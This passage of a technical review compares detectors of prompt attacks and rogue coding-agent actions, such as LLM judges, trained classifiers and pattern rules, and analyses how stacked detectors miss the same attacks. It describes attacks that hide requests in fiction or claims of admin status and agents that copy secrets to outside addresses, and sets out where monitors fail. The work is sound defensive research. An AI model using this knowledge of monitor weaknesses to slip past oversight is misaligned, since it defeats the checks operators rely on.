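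The tester has each detector's verdict on each prompt, so the experiment does produce the missing information, but reports seldom include it. Young's significance tests allow a rough reconstruction for this pair. The two accuracies differ by about 36 prompts, which fixes $b-c$ in McNemar's formula. Young reports a difference with $p<0.001$, which requires $\chi^2$ to exceed 10.8 and so puts $b+c$ below about 120. WildGuard was therefore right on at most about 45 of the roughly 212 prompts that Qwen3Guard got wrong, including both misses and false alarms, and both models got the others wrong.

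## Comparisons of trained detectors with a language model judge

A prompted judge often catches more attacks than trained detectors do on the same cases, with fewer false alarms. However, testers usually write the judge's instructions for the specific task and run the trained detectors as downloaded, so the judge has information that the detectors lack. The judge's lead also depends on the underlying model and the wording of its instructions. In one comparison, changing only the wording raised a judge's performance from far below that of the best trained detector to the same level.

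### Twelve detectors on a government's chatbot prompts

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) tested five ready-made detectors and seven judges on 929 prompts. They work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which runs one of these judges as a shared guardrail for public-service chatbots. They picked 770 harmless prompts by hand from the chatbots' real traffic. Some are "false-positive traps", legitimate instructions that look like attacks. In one, the user tells the bot to ignore nearly all the earlier prompts, then asks whether a taxi fare is claimable.

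The other 159 prompts are attacks that Le and colleagues generated with PAIR, an automated method. One LLM writes an attack, the target chatbot answers, and an LLM evaluates the result so that the first LLM can revise its prompt. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and evaluated the results.

The judge must follow a fixed sequence of steps. It first disregards any fictional, academic or historical framing and finds the core request. It then assigns the request to a category, such as "workflow instruction" or "detailed harm methods", and rates the potential harm. Finally, it critiques its draft verdict in writing and gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Le and colleagues converted the verdict and confidence into one of six scores, from 0 (safe, high confidence) to 1 (attack, high confidence). They applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector, which for a judge reproduces its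 verdict.

The ready-made detectors are Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, two small classifiers (Meta's PromptGuard and one from ProtectAI), and two guard models (the smallest Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard). Le and colleagues don't publish false-alarm counts, so the counts below are calculated from precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
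|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | 7.1% | 37.1% | 0.12 | 767 | 0.63 |
| PromptGuard | 40.3% | 15.7% | 0.23 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 32.1% | 39.6% | 0.35 | 133 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 53.8% | 54.1% | 0.54 | 74 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 88.6% | 73.6% | 0.80 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.6% | 81.1% | 0.81 | 29 | 1.44 |
| Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 82.1% | 86.8% | 0.84 | 30 | 1.52 |
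| Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 89.9% | 0.83 | 42 | 1.85 |
| Judge: Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 79.8% | 91.8% | 0.85 | 37 | 2.02 |
| Judge: GPT-5 mini | 89.8% | 83.0% | 0.86 | 15 | 2.67 |
| Judge: GPT-5.1 | 97.7% | 78.6% | 0.87 | 3 | 4.04 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5% | 89.3% | 0.86 | 28 | 5.88 |

The Bedrock row is probably an error. If it is correct, the product flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks, which is far worse than guessing. If somebody swapped its two outputs by mistake, the product actually caught 100 attacks with three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.76. A swap like this, or some other set-up fault, seems much more likely than a commercial filter that blocks nearly all harmless prompts and misses most attacks. Le and colleagues do not discuss the anomaly, and the data do not support their conclusion that their judges surpass Bedrock.

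F1 also hides a trade-off among the judges between missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-5.1 missed 34 attacks, more than any other judge, but has the highest F1 because it raised only three false alarms. Le and colleagues point out that even their fastest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, has a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard. Flash-Lite caught 12 more attacks but raised 14 more false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 2.1% for Flash-Lite and 3.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Precision in real use should be somewhat better for both, because the harmless test prompts include so many traps.

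### How fair the GovTech comparison is

The default threshold of 0.5 does not explain the gap between the classifiers and the judges, although it can put a classifier at a disadvantage. Every judge caught at least 125 attacks with no more than 42 false alarms. ProtectAI's classifier caught 63 with 133 false alarms. It would need a stricter threshold to raise as few false alarms as the judges, and would then catch 63 attacks or fewer. The same argument applies to Qwen3Guard, which caught 86. PromptGuard and the Gemini 3 Flash judge each raised 37 false alarms, but PromptGuard caught 25 attacks while the judge caught 146.

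Only gpt-oss-safeguard comes close to the judges. It raised 15 false alarms, the same number as the GPT-5 mini judge, but caught 117 attacks while the judge caught 132. The 95% intervals for recall overlap, at roughly 66% to 80% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 76% to 88% for the judge, so the judge's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard is uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the judge's instructions match the test set so closely. Many of the traps are blunt workflow instructions, and the first step in the judge's decision tree is to check whether the input is a workflow instruction and, if so, normally to classify it as legitimate. One harmless test prompt is a demand to change the system prompt to keep responses under a certain length, and under one of the judge's rules, instructions about output do not count as attempts to get around safety. The attacks hide requests inside fiction, research, code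 or claims of administrator status, and the instructions include warnings about most of these by name. Le and colleagues do not describe a separate set of prompts for developing the instructions. They may have written the instructions with the test prompts in view, or the instructions and the prompts may both reflect what the team had seen in production. In either case, the small classifiers received only the text of the prompt.

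The labels depend on the operator's policy too. One of the published examples labelled as an attack asks how a community can organise against government policies it dislikes, which many moderators elsewhere would allow as ordinary politics. One of the examples labelled harmless gives the bot a well-known jailbreak persona and then asks it to add up some figures. A classifier trained on jailbreaks will flag that persona, which is correct by its own definition. The judge receives a description of what this operator wants blocked, but PromptGuard has no input for such a description.

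GPT-4o's role in making the attacks could bias the results for or against LLM judges. If different LLMs tend to classify the same prompts as attacks, those that GPT-4o wrote and evaluated will be easy for other LLMs to detect, and Le and colleagues describe no human check of the labels. But the search also favoured prompts that worked on chatbots built on LLMs, which may have made the attacks harder for LLM judges to detect. Writing style alone may also separate the attacks from the harmless prompts, because GPT-4o wrote all the attacks and people wrote all the harmless prompts. A word-count baseline, like the one Sadhu and colleagues ran on public benchmarks, would show how well style separates them.

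Finally, the test prompts are private, so outsiders cannot check any of this. Le and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that public collections rely on outdated attack templates and overly simple harmless prompts, and they publish the judge's full instructions, so anyone can try the judge on other data. They do not address the fit between the instructions and the test set, GPT-4o's role or the default threshold. The limitations they list are the small sample and the variation in a judge's verdicts between runs.

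The study is decent evidence that an operator without training data will do better by writing careful instructions for an LLM than by downloading a small classifier. It only weakly supports the broader claim that small classifiers are inadequate for such attacks, because nobody trained a classifier on them. In Zizzo and colleagues' comparison, small fine-tuned classifiers kept up with much larger LLM-based defences.

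### Mixtures of judges

Le and colleagues then tested whether several judges do better together. A mixture flags a prompt when the weighted average of its members' scores exceeds a threshold:

$$\sum_i w_i s_i > \tau, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from judge $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\tau$ is the threshold. They took five of the seven judges and tried every pair, triple and quadruple, 25 mixtures in all. To choose the weights and threshold, they split the prompts into five parts, used a grid search to find the values with the best F1 on four parts, and tested those values on the fifth. They repeated this with each part as the test set and averaged the results, so each test used prompts that had not been used to set the weights being tested. But they compared all 25 mixtures on the same 929 prompts, so the best mixture's score is probably a little too high.

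GPT-5.1 was the best single judge in this experiment, with an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised the F1 to 0.896, and then adding Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it to 0.901, the highest score. The total gain of 0.021 corresponds to catching about five or six more of the 159 attacks. Some of the smaller gains that Le and colleagues report, such as 0.002, correspond to less than one prompt.

Eleven of the 25 mixtures did worse than their best single member (6 of 10 pairs, 4 of 10 triples and 1 of 5 quadruples). Le and colleagues conclude that larger mixtures are more likely to lower performance because they compare each triple with the best pair inside it and each quadruple with the best triple inside it, so the standard rises as the mixture grows. The choice of judges mattered more than the size of the mixture. All seven mixtures that contain both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini beat their best member.

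Overfitting explains the losses better than conflicting signals between judges, the explanation Le and colleagues give. A weighted average can always match its best member by giving that member nearly all the weight. In a pair, a weight of 0.9 on one judge and a threshold of 0.5 reproduce that judge's verdicts exactly. Le and colleagues say their grid covers every distinct decision rule, so the search could always find a rule at least as good as the best member on the four parts it used. Where the chosen rule did worse on the fifth part, it had fitted chance features of the other four, which is unsurprising with about 127 attacks to choose weights on.

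Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini for labelling data offline. If those labels were later used to test GPT-5.1 as a judge, its score would be inflated, because errors it shares with the labels would count as correct. They do not report how often their judges missed the same attacks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error a mixture of judges could remove.

### A judge and pattern rules on agents' actions

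*StepShield* compares detectors with a language model judge on coding agents, where a detector reads each proposed action before it runs. The main test has 108 runs in which the agent departs from its task, for example by copying secrets to an outside address, and 108 in which an agent completes a matching task faithfully. A run counts as flagged if the detector flags any step. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini with a structured safety prompt, and the main detector compared with it is a set of 847 pattern rules drawn from security catalogues. The benchmark also includes a checker with 23 categories of behavioural constraint, and a cascade in which the rules decide the clear cases and only the uncertain ones go to the judge.

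Half the runs in this test are rogue, so the table gives precision at the 8.1% share found in StepShield's larger collection:

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% |
| Behavioural constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 7.8% |
| Rules, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 13% |

Flagging runs at random would give a precision of 8.1%, so an alert from the rules carries almost no information. Their 86% recall also overstates their performance. On average the rules fired five steps before the agent did anything wrong, and only 23% of their detections came at the first bad step or within the three steps after it, compared with 89% of the judge's. Most of the rules' other detections were false alarms on harmless steps in runs that later went bad.

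These rates come from only 108 clean runs, and the judge flagged six of them. The 95% interval for the judge's false-alarm rate is about 3% to 12%, so its precision could be between about 42% and 76% if recall stays the same.

The results on StepShield's larger paired set of 1,278 runs are also much less favourable to the judge. Its false-alarm rate was 36.4%, compared with 18.6% for the rules, whereas on the smaller set the judge's rate was the lower of the two. The judge's recall dropped to 62%, and its precision at the 8.1% base rate would be 13% instead of 60%. StepShield attributes the difference in false alarms to the paired set's clean runs, which came from the same templates as the rules and so were easy for the rules and hard for the judge. This explains why the rules did better, but it is less clear why the templates would be hard for a judge that was not trained on them. Clean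 runs also cannot affect recall, so they do not explain its drop. StepShield treats the smaller set as the unbiased one, but an operator has no obvious way to know which set its own agents resemble.

### Changing the model or the instructions

"LLM judge" covers detectors of very different quality. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, propose a system in which LLM agents debate whether a chatbot's response violates a written policy. The simpler judges they ran for comparison are more useful here, because they tried two sets of instructions on two models. These detectors label responses, not incoming prompts. The figures are averages over eight test sets:

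| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, plain instructions | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, plain instructions | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-70B, told to reason | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to reason | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.84 |

GPT-OSS-20B beat the larger Llama model by 20 points of accuracy with the plain instructions, but the difference almost vanished with the reasoning instructions. The reasoning instructions may have helped GPT-OSS-20B so little because it already reasons before it answers. Trained detectors look much better than Llama with the plain instructions, but Llama with the reasoning instructions does about as well as WildGuard. Having several agents vote instead of using one reasoning judge left Llama's average accuracy at 0.86 and raised GPT-OSS's from 0.85 to 0.86.

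StepShield separately tested the wording of the judge's instructions on its larger paired set. With a minimal question about whether a step is safe, the judge had 52% recall and a 44.2% false-alarm rate. A structured prompt that listed violation types and examples raised recall to 62% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 36.4%. Both measures improved, so the structured prompt made the judge better at telling safe steps from unsafe ones and did not just shift its threshold. Also asking for explicit reasoning raised recall by only two percentage points and lowered the false-alarm rate by one.

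Le and colleagues ran a similar comparison between their structured instructions and those in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which ask directly for a verdict and a confidence score. Their instructions gave a higher F1 with every model they tried. However, they tested both on the same private prompts, so the result may partly reflect how closely their instructions match those prompts. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning mode lowered F1 in every case. This need not conflict with Sadhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning lifted an 8B judge from chance to an AUC of 0.849, because GovTech's judge already has to write out its reasoning before the verdict and the built-in mode only adds more.

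StepShield also compared underlying models, but its table mixes results from two test sets. On the 216-run test, OpenAI's o4-mini caught 88% of rogue runs with one false alarm, while Claude Opus 4 caught 93% with six. On the larger paired set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini performed about equally well, with 67% recall and a 38.3% false-alarm rate for Gemini and 62% and 36.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini looks much worse in the table because its figures from the paired set appear alongside GPT-4.1-mini's 95% and 5.6% from the 216-run test.

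### Cost and latency

In the GovTech tests, the deployed judge took 1.52 seconds per prompt, 38 times as long as the small classifiers, which took 0.04. The exact ratio means little, because Le and colleagues ran the small classifiers and Qwen3Guard on an Apple laptop chip and reached gpt-oss-safeguard through a commercial service. The gap is still large enough to matter to users if the chatbot has to wait for the verdict before it answers. Even when judges run in parallel, a mixture takes as long as its slowest member, so any mixture with GPT-5.1 takes about four seconds or more.

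StepShield reports that its GPT-4.1-mini judge costs \$0.30 per thousand steps and a Claude Opus 4 judge costs \$15, though the Opus judge's verdicts were no better on the 216-run test. The latency figures are less reliable, since StepShield gives both 320 and 710 milliseconds for what appears to be the same configuration.

The cascade cut the judge's cost by about 74%, because the rules settled about three-quarters of the steps on their own. But it also multiplied false alarms by eight and lost a fifth of the judge's detections. The rules gave wrong verdicts with high confidence on many steps, and those steps were never passed to the judge. A cheap detector saves money safely only if its confident verdicts are accurate, and StepShield's rules did not meet that condition.

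Several companies now sell decision models, which aim to give an LLM's judgement at closer to a classifier's price. A decision model typically reads the text and the question in one pass and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Geada, Misiura and Cyril's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026), a vendor test from Red Hat, compares one called Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, by the email security company Abnormal, tests 40 models on a related but different task, using 1,985 synthetic emails. Larger models generally had better composite scores, but at 99% precision most models, including all 34 open decision models, caught only a small fraction of attacks. A cheap model can therefore have an adequate composite score and still miss most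 attacks at the precision an operator needs.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares recall at a matched false-alarm rate. A judge like GovTech's has only six possible scores, so a tester cannot set it to an arbitrary rate. It is easier to measure the judge's false-alarm rate first, on separate harmless prompts, and then set the classifier's threshold to match. Husain and Saha (2026) note in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that leaving the threshold at 0.5 is a common mistake with decision models too. Abnormal's method of fixing precision also makes the comparison fair, but only within one test set, because the same threshold gives a different precision when attacks are rarer.

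The detectors also need the same information as the judge. Guard models such as gpt-oss-safeguard accept a written policy, so the tester can give them the judge's definitions word for word. A small classifier cannot take a policy as input, but the tester can fine-tune it on labelled prompts from the same operator. Le and colleagues could have made such a training set from their real traffic and attack generator. Testing a classifier fine-tuned on it would show whether their judges outperformed the detectors because LLMs are better at the task or because the LLMs were given a description of it.

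Testers should finalize the judge's instructions before running the test and do all their revising on other prompts. StepShield's results suggest that wording alone can change recall by about ten points, so a tester who tries several versions on the test set and reports the best will overstate the judge's accuracy. Reporting a plain version alongside the polished one would help. The text a judge reads can also influence it, and static prompts don't test for this weakness.

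The labels should come from people who apply the operator's policy without seeing any detector's output. StepShield comes closer to this than the GovTech study but still falls short. LLMs generated its runs and another LLM checked them. According to the main text, annotators reviewed every run, but according to the appendix, four authors reviewed the runs on which the checker disagreed and a 20% sample of the rest. If the appendix is right, no person reviewed most of the labels that the generating and checking LLMs agreed on, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as those LLMs would have them scored as correct.

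## What probability theory says about combining detectors

Operators usually justify adding a second detector by multiplying miss rates. In Yang's data on agents' actions, the pattern rules miss 13.4% of the actions they should block, and one LLM judge misses 10.5%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.134 × 0.105, or about 1.4%. A third independent detector that misses 10% would cut this to 0.14%, and an operator could make the miss rate as low as they wanted by adding more mediocre detectors.

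Two detectors are independent if the chance that one misses an attack is the same whether or not the other missed it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that researchers who study combined safeguards infer independence from how different the components look, without measuring it. Both detectors must also receive the same input, so the calculation does not apply when an attacker writes a separate prompt to defeat each one.

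### The joint miss rate of two detectors

Record each detector's result on an attack as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two results is the joint miss rate minus the product of the separate miss rates. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, phi ($\varphi$). Rearranging gives

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

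where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate miss rates. This holds exactly for any two detectors run on the same attacks, whatever causes their errors. Multiplication is the special case where phi is 0.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. If a test finds 5%, phi is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. Here is the same pair at other values of phi:

| Phi | Joint miss rate | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
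|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The second detector is still useful at a phi of 0.44 because it halves the miss rate, although an independent detector would reduce it tenfold. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation shrinks the gain from a second detector but removes it only if the second catches nothing that the first misses.

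Even a phi of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate in this example. The relative effect is larger for more accurate detectors. If each misses only 1% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 0.01% under independence and 0.11% with a phi of 0.1, which is eleven times as high.

Phi can reach 1 only if the two detectors miss exactly the same attacks, which is impossible if one misses more attacks than the other. For $p_1 \le p_2$, the maximum is

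$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If one detector misses 5% of attacks and the other misses those same attacks plus another 15%, the second adds nothing to the first. Yet phi is only 0.46, about the same as for the pair above that shared half its misses. Comparing phi between pairs is therefore misleading unless the tester also reports the highest phi that each pair's miss rates allow.

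### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of layers. The measure is the number of independent detectors, each missing at the stack's geometric-mean rate $g$, that would give the observed joint miss rate:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}, \qquad g = (p_1p_2\cdots p_k)^{1/k}$$

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 5% give the same protection as ln(0.05)/ln(0.10), or 1.30, independent detectors. A stack of $k$ detectors is equivalent to $k$ independent ones if its joint miss rate equals the product of the separate miss rates, and to more than $k$ if the detectors miss the same attacks less often than chance would predict.

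The lowest possible value is not always 1. A stack cannot miss more attacks than its most accurate member does, so

$$n_{\text{mult}} \ge \frac{\ln(\min_i p_i)}{\ln g}$$

The pair with miss rates of 5% and 20% also has a geometric mean of 10%. If the first detector's misses all lie within the second's, the joint miss rate is 5% and the measure is again 1.30, but this is the floor, the lowest value possible for this pair. To separate the two cases, Yang also reports how far the value lies from the floor towards full independence, which is 30% of the way for the pair with equal miss rates and zero for the other. The original measure is almost useless when one detector is very weak. With miss rates of 10% and 90%, the floor is 1.91, so the result is close to 2, the value for full independence, even if the weak detector adds nothing.

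The measure excludes detector accuracy by design, so a high value does not mean that a stack is good either. For example, two independent detectors that each miss half of all attacks score a perfect 2, but together they let a quarter of attacks through.

With three or more detectors, phi for each pair does not determine the joint miss rate. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and phi is 0 for every pair. Each pair then jointly misses 1% of attacks. If all three pairs miss the same attacks, the joint miss rate for the three detectors is 1%, ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates. If each pair misses entirely different attacks, the joint miss rate is 0. The tester therefore has to count the attacks that every detector missed.

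The number of attacks that both detectors miss is often very small. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will miss about three attacks in 300. Even a test of 300 attacks with no joint misses cannot show that the pair does better than independent detectors would, because the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is still about 1%. The same limit applies to the false alarm rate when 300 harmless prompts produce no false alarms.

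### False alarms add up

Under the any-one-fires rule, a harmless request gets through only if every detector stays silent. If $k$ detectors each have a false-alarm rate $q$ and their errors are independent, the stack's rate is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If five detectors each have a 2% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, a stack that flags a request when any detector does has a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all five wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the rate stays at 2%. The operator wants this overlap in false alarms, but also wants the detectors to miss different attacks, so that one catches what another misses. Testers have to measure the two kinds of overlap separately, since one requires harmless requests and the other requires attacks.

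Adding detectors can make alerts less useful even when the detectors miss attacks independently. Suppose each of the five detectors also misses 10% of attacks, all errors are independent, and one request in a thousand is an attack. A single detector has a precision of 4.3%. The stack catches practically every attack, but its precision is 1.0%. To hold the stack's false-alarm rate at 2%, the operator would need to lower each detector's rate to about 0.4%, and the stricter thresholds would make every detector miss more attacks. Testers should therefore match false-alarm rates when they compare a stack with its best single detector, as they should when they compare a judge with a classifier.

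Other rules trade the two errors differently. These figures are for three independent detectors, each with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate:

| The stack flags when | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector fires | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two fire | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three fire | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Majority vote is the only one of the three rules that improves on a single detector in both columns. This improvement depends on the detectors' errors being independent. If the three detectors make exactly the same errors, all three rows become 10% and 2%, the same as for a single detector.

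### Cascades

In a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, where both stages must flag an exchange to block it, recall is a product of conditional recalls:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{stage 1 flags}\mid\text{attack})\times P(\text{stage 2 flags}\mid\text{attack, stage 1 flagged})$$

The second factor is stage 2's recall on the attacks that stage 1 flagged, which usually differs from its recall on all attacks. A third stage would add another factor, its recall on the attacks that both earlier stages flagged.

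If the two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 5%, then 15% of attacks get past at least one of them, and the cascade's recall is 85%. Of every 100 attacks, 90 reach stage 2 and it catches 85 of those, so its conditional recall is 94%, compared with 90% on all attacks. The cascade's recall would be 81% if the misses were independent and 90% if they overlapped completely. Overlapping misses help this kind of cascade because the two stages then miss fewer distinct attacks between them.

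A cascade raises more false alarms when its two stages tend to flag the same harmless requests. Suppose stage 1 flags 10% of harmless requests and stage 2, tested alone, flags 2%. If their false alarms were independent, the cascade's false-alarm rate would be 0.2%. If stage 1 also flags every harmless request that stage 2 flags, the rate is 2%. Overlap close to this seems likely when both stages react to the same alarming words. Testing stage 2 on the harmless requests that stage 1 flags, then multiplying the result by stage 1's rate, would give the correct figure.

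The two-threshold design that Kramár and colleagues use has a different formula, because the first stage can block requests by itself:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{above upper}\mid\text{attack}) + P(\text{between}\mid\text{attack})\times P(\text{LLM flags}\mid\text{attack, between})$$

If 60% of attacks score above the upper threshold, 30% score between the two thresholds, and the LLM catches 80% of those, recall is 84%. A perfect LLM would raise recall only to 90%, because the 10% of attacks that score below the lower threshold never reach it.

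### Why separately built detectors fail together

Detectors may not make independent errors, even if the teams that built them never communicated. Software engineers assumed that errors would be independent when they had several teams write a program to one specification and took a majority vote of the outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this assumption fails whenever some inputs are harder than others.

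They define $\theta(x)$ as the proportion of all the programs that developers might write for the task that would fail on input $x$. For detectors, it is the proportion that would miss attack $x$, or how hard that attack is to catch. If two teams work independently, the chance that both detectors miss a given attack is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all attacks gives

$$P_{\text{joint}} = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

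The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if all attacks are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

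Suppose that 80% of attacks are easy and no detector misses them, while any detector has a 50% chance of missing each of the other 20%. Every detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. Two detectors jointly miss a quarter of the hard attacks, or 5% of all attacks. These are the same rates as in the earlier example, with a phi of 0.44, even though the two detectors have nothing in common except the attacks they face. Each further detector only halves the joint miss rate, so getting it below 0.2% takes seven detectors, rather than the three expected from multiplying their individual miss rates.

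The same example shows that a positive phi is weak evidence of a shared flaw, such as training on the same data. Phi also depends on the mix of easy and hard attacks in the test set, so a value measured on one set may not hold on another. If the tester removed the easy attacks from this example, each detector would miss 50%, the pair would jointly miss 25%, and phi would be 0.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, all programs succeed on 99% of inputs and the average program fails on 2 in 10,000. A majority vote would then need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the five it would need if the programs failed independently.

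Their theorem describes the average over many pairs of programs, so a particular pair can still fail on entirely different inputs. The theorem also assumes that the teams work independently, which probably makes detectors seem more independent than they are. Developers often train on the same public datasets, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the safeguards in their stack all operate on the same protected model.

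### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

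Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 127 tests, given their separate failure counts. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

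One pair shows why phi should be reported with its maximum possible value. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of those plus 613 others. Phi for this pair is only 0.59, although the failures overlap as much as the two programs' totals allow.

Some of the shared failures came from the same reasoning error. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. Around half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, but also that common faults may be more likely to survive testing.

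*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program in a fault-tolerant system more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. This matters for detectors because operators patch them when an attack gets through. If operators patch all their detectors against the same known attacks, a disproportionate share of the remaining attacks may be ones that every detector misses.

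Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications, and the programs were small and written mostly by people with little professional experience. Redundancy still helped on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports that majority votes of three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

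### Detectors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption and let teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. For one detector built by method A and another by method B, the joint miss rate is on average

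$$P_{\text{joint}} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to be hard for both methods and negative if attacks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller conclude that failures can in theory overlap less than they would if they were independent.

Suppose pattern rules and trained classifiers each miss half of the attacks in their own hardest 20% and catch everything else. If the hard attacks are the same for both, and the two miss them independently, the joint miss rate is 5%. If only half of the hard attacks are shared, it is 2.5%, and if none are, it is zero. This is the best theoretical reason to combine detectors that work in different ways. However, different mechanisms do not guarantee different hard cases, because an attack that is unusual enough may evade both.

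Other things being equal, spreading detectors evenly over the available methods gives the lowest joint miss rate under the any-one-fires rule. With five detectors and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This does not hold for majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases where a vote of three programs built by different methods is less reliable than a vote of three built by the same method.

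Detectors rarely have equal miss rates, so a more diverse pair may protect less well. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of attacks. Adding a similar detector that also misses 10%, but catches half of the first one's misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. Adding an independent detector that misses 60% of attacks lowers it only to 6%, even though this pair is more diverse, with a phi of 0 instead of 0.44. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where two programs written by the better method can outperform a more diverse pair.

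Research on combining classifiers supports this caution. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten statistics that measure how differently classifiers err. Their four experiments raised doubts about whether these measures are useful for building ensembles in practice, despite proven links between diversity and accuracy in some special cases. In a companion study of three-classifier ensembles on two datasets, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only two measures correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of some combination methods: a measure of difficulty and the double-fault rate, which is the share of cases that both classifiers in a pair get wrong. This did not surprise them, because both measures are indirectly connected to the ensemble's accuracy. For two detectors under the any-one-fires rule, the double-fault rate on attacks is the joint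 miss rate.

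## Tests of combined detectors on the same labelled inputs

Testers usually measure a stack's joint misses by running every detector on every labelled case and recording the verdicts in a table, with one row per case and one column per detector. They can then work out from the table what any stack would have done, without making more model calls. Five detectors, for example, make 26 possible stacks of two or more. If testing stopped at the first alarm, as a live system might, the table would lack the remaining detectors' verdicts on that case.

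Some studies publish only the totals for a few stacks. Simple arithmetic on those totals often gives part of the overlap, and several of the counts below were calculated this way.

### Pairs of judges, and rules paired with a judge

Yang built a table of this kind for 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. The labels mark 560 of them to block, 379 to allow and 180 to warn about. Misses are counted only among the actions to block and false alarms only among those to allow, so the warning cases count towards neither. The five detectors are AgentTrust's set of 174 pattern rules and four judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

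The judges received each action's type, tool, content and parameters, but not its human-written description. For 126 of the 560 harmful actions, the description contains a word that reveals the action is harmful. The rules' input included the descriptions, but blanking them changed only two of the rules' 560 verdicts.

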